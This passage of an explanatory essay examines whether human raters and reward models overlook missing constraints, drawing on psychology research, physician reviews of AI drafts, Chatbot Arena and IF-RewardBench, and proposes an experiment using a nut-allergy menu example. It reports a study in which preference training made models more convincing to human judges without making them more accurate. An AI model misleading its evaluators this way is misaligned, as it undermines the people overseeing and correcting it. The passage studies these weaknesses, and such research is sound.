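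### Whether people overlook what is absent

Reward models learn from human raters' preferences, so it matters whether raters notice omissions. Psychologists have found that people find it harder to learn from a feature's absence than from its presence. In *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (1980), Newman, Wolff and Hearst asked people to work out the rule that separated "good" displays of symbols from the others. People learned the rule much more easily when a distinctive symbol marked the good displays than when its absence did. Earlier experiments had found the same effect in pigeons.

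People also tend not to notice when a list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. When the researchers removed branches, people should have assigned those cases to "all other problems", but they assigned far too few. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. In a related tendency that consumer researchers call omission neglect, people form confident opinions of a product from the features described and give little thought to those left out.

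These findings suggest that a rater would overlook a missing constraint more often than a false statement, but the most direct evidence from reviews of AI-written text conflicts with this. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, catching roughly a quarter to a third of each. By contrast, the automatic judges of clinical notes in that paper were far better at finding added or altered facts than missing ones.

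The two lines of research may not conflict. A physician knows what a reply about a new medicine ought to cover and can use that knowledge as a checklist for omissions. A false statement in a fluent draft can also be hard to find, since the reader has to doubt it before looking it up. The equal rates could also reflect the particular errors that the researchers planted, because an obscure false detail is easier to miss than an obvious omission. The clinical-note paper treats its comparison with physicians as only indicative, since the task and the texts were different. The equal rates are not reassuring, because the physicians missed at least two thirds of both the false statements and the omissions.

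People find many omissions when they are asked to look for them and have the source to check against. The same paper cites three human audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Such auditors compare the note with a record of the consultation and count what is missing. The percentages don't measure how many omissions the auditors overlooked.

A reviewer can check a false sentence on its own but has to read the whole text to confirm that something is missing. A small part of the paper's validation illustrates this. One of its authors, a physician, reviewed ten supposed omissions that an earlier check had rejected. The physician accepted eight of the rejections and declined to judge the other two, for which the review sheet had shown only part of the note. On one of these, the physician commented that more of the note would be needed.

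Reviewers also have to decide which omissions matter. The same physician graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral without seeing the grades that two language models had agreed on or settled. The physician's grades matched the models' on 14 facts and never differed by more than one level. But the physician graded as critical only three of the seven facts that the models had put in that group. Seven facts are too few to show whose judgment is better, but they do show that even a written scale leaves room for disagreement about what is essential.

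### What preference raters reward

Unlike auditors, people who rate chat responses usually choose the better of two without a checklist, and polish can influence the choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowd workers score responses for overall quality and mark specific kinds of error. Refusing to answer had the strongest effect on the overall score, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The researchers also had models write in a more or less assertive tone. Tone affected which responses raters liked, and raters also found fewer factual errors in assertive responses than they should have.

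Those models are old, but later work found similar effects with stronger ones. Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question and vote between answers from two anonymous models. In 2024, its researchers added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula as separate terms, much like the 1.2 for polish in the invented example. Length had by far the largest effect of the features they tested, and several models changed rank once the formula accounted for style. The formula had no term for missed constraints, because nobody had checked the answers for them. Longer answers may also be more complete, so some of the preference for length could be justified.

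Training can then exploit what raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers from models before and after preference training. After training, the rate at which people approved incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The study tested wrong answers rather than missing constraints, but the same weakness would make raters more likely to approve a persuasive answer that omits a constraint.

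A checklist helps human raters but doesn't make them reliable. For *IF-RewardBench*, trained students judged each constraint separately, and the first two annotators' agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People in the human baseline scored 0.78 at finding violated constraints for single requests but 0.71 for conversations with several turns, where a constraint might come from an earlier message. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69 on both, so people lost most of their advantage when they had to remember earlier messages.

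### Not noticing and not minding

A preference vote doesn't record why the rater chose a response. In the invented example, every rater might notice that the menu leaves out the allergy and treat this as a modest fault. The same votes could also come from a group in which a few raters notice the omission and reject the menu outright, while the rest notice only how polished it is.

Without any penalty for the omission, a polish advantage of 1.2 makes raters choose the polished menu 77% of the time. If a share q of them notices the missing allergy and always rejects that menu, then:

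P(polished menu preferred) = (1 − q) × 0.77

With q at 22%, the result is still 60%. If raters noticed as often as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions, a quarter to a third of the time, the polished menu would still win between 51% and 58% of the votes. It would lose its majority only if more than about 35% of raters noticed. The value of polish is invented, so these figures only illustrate how a reward model could learn to prefer a dangerous menu even when all the raters it learns from consider a nut allergy decisive.

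None of the studies above isolates the choice between a plain answer that respects the constraint and a polished one that ignores it. The tests of reward models keep quality equal, the studies of raters vary tone or measure length, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study reviewed drafts instead of choosing between them. An experiment could use four versions of the same menu, plain or polished, with the allergy either respected or ignored. Votes between equally polished versions would measure the penalty for ignoring the allergy, and votes between versions that both respect it would measure the preference for polish. The most important comparison would be between the plain menu that respects the allergy and the polished one that ignores it.

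Researchers could then ask the raters whether they had noticed the allergy, and have a second group list the host's constraints before voting. If the second group rejected the dangerous menu and the first did not, raters would mainly need help noticing what was missing. If the second group still preferred the dangerous menu, a checklist would not be enough, and developers would have to reward only answers that met the constraint.
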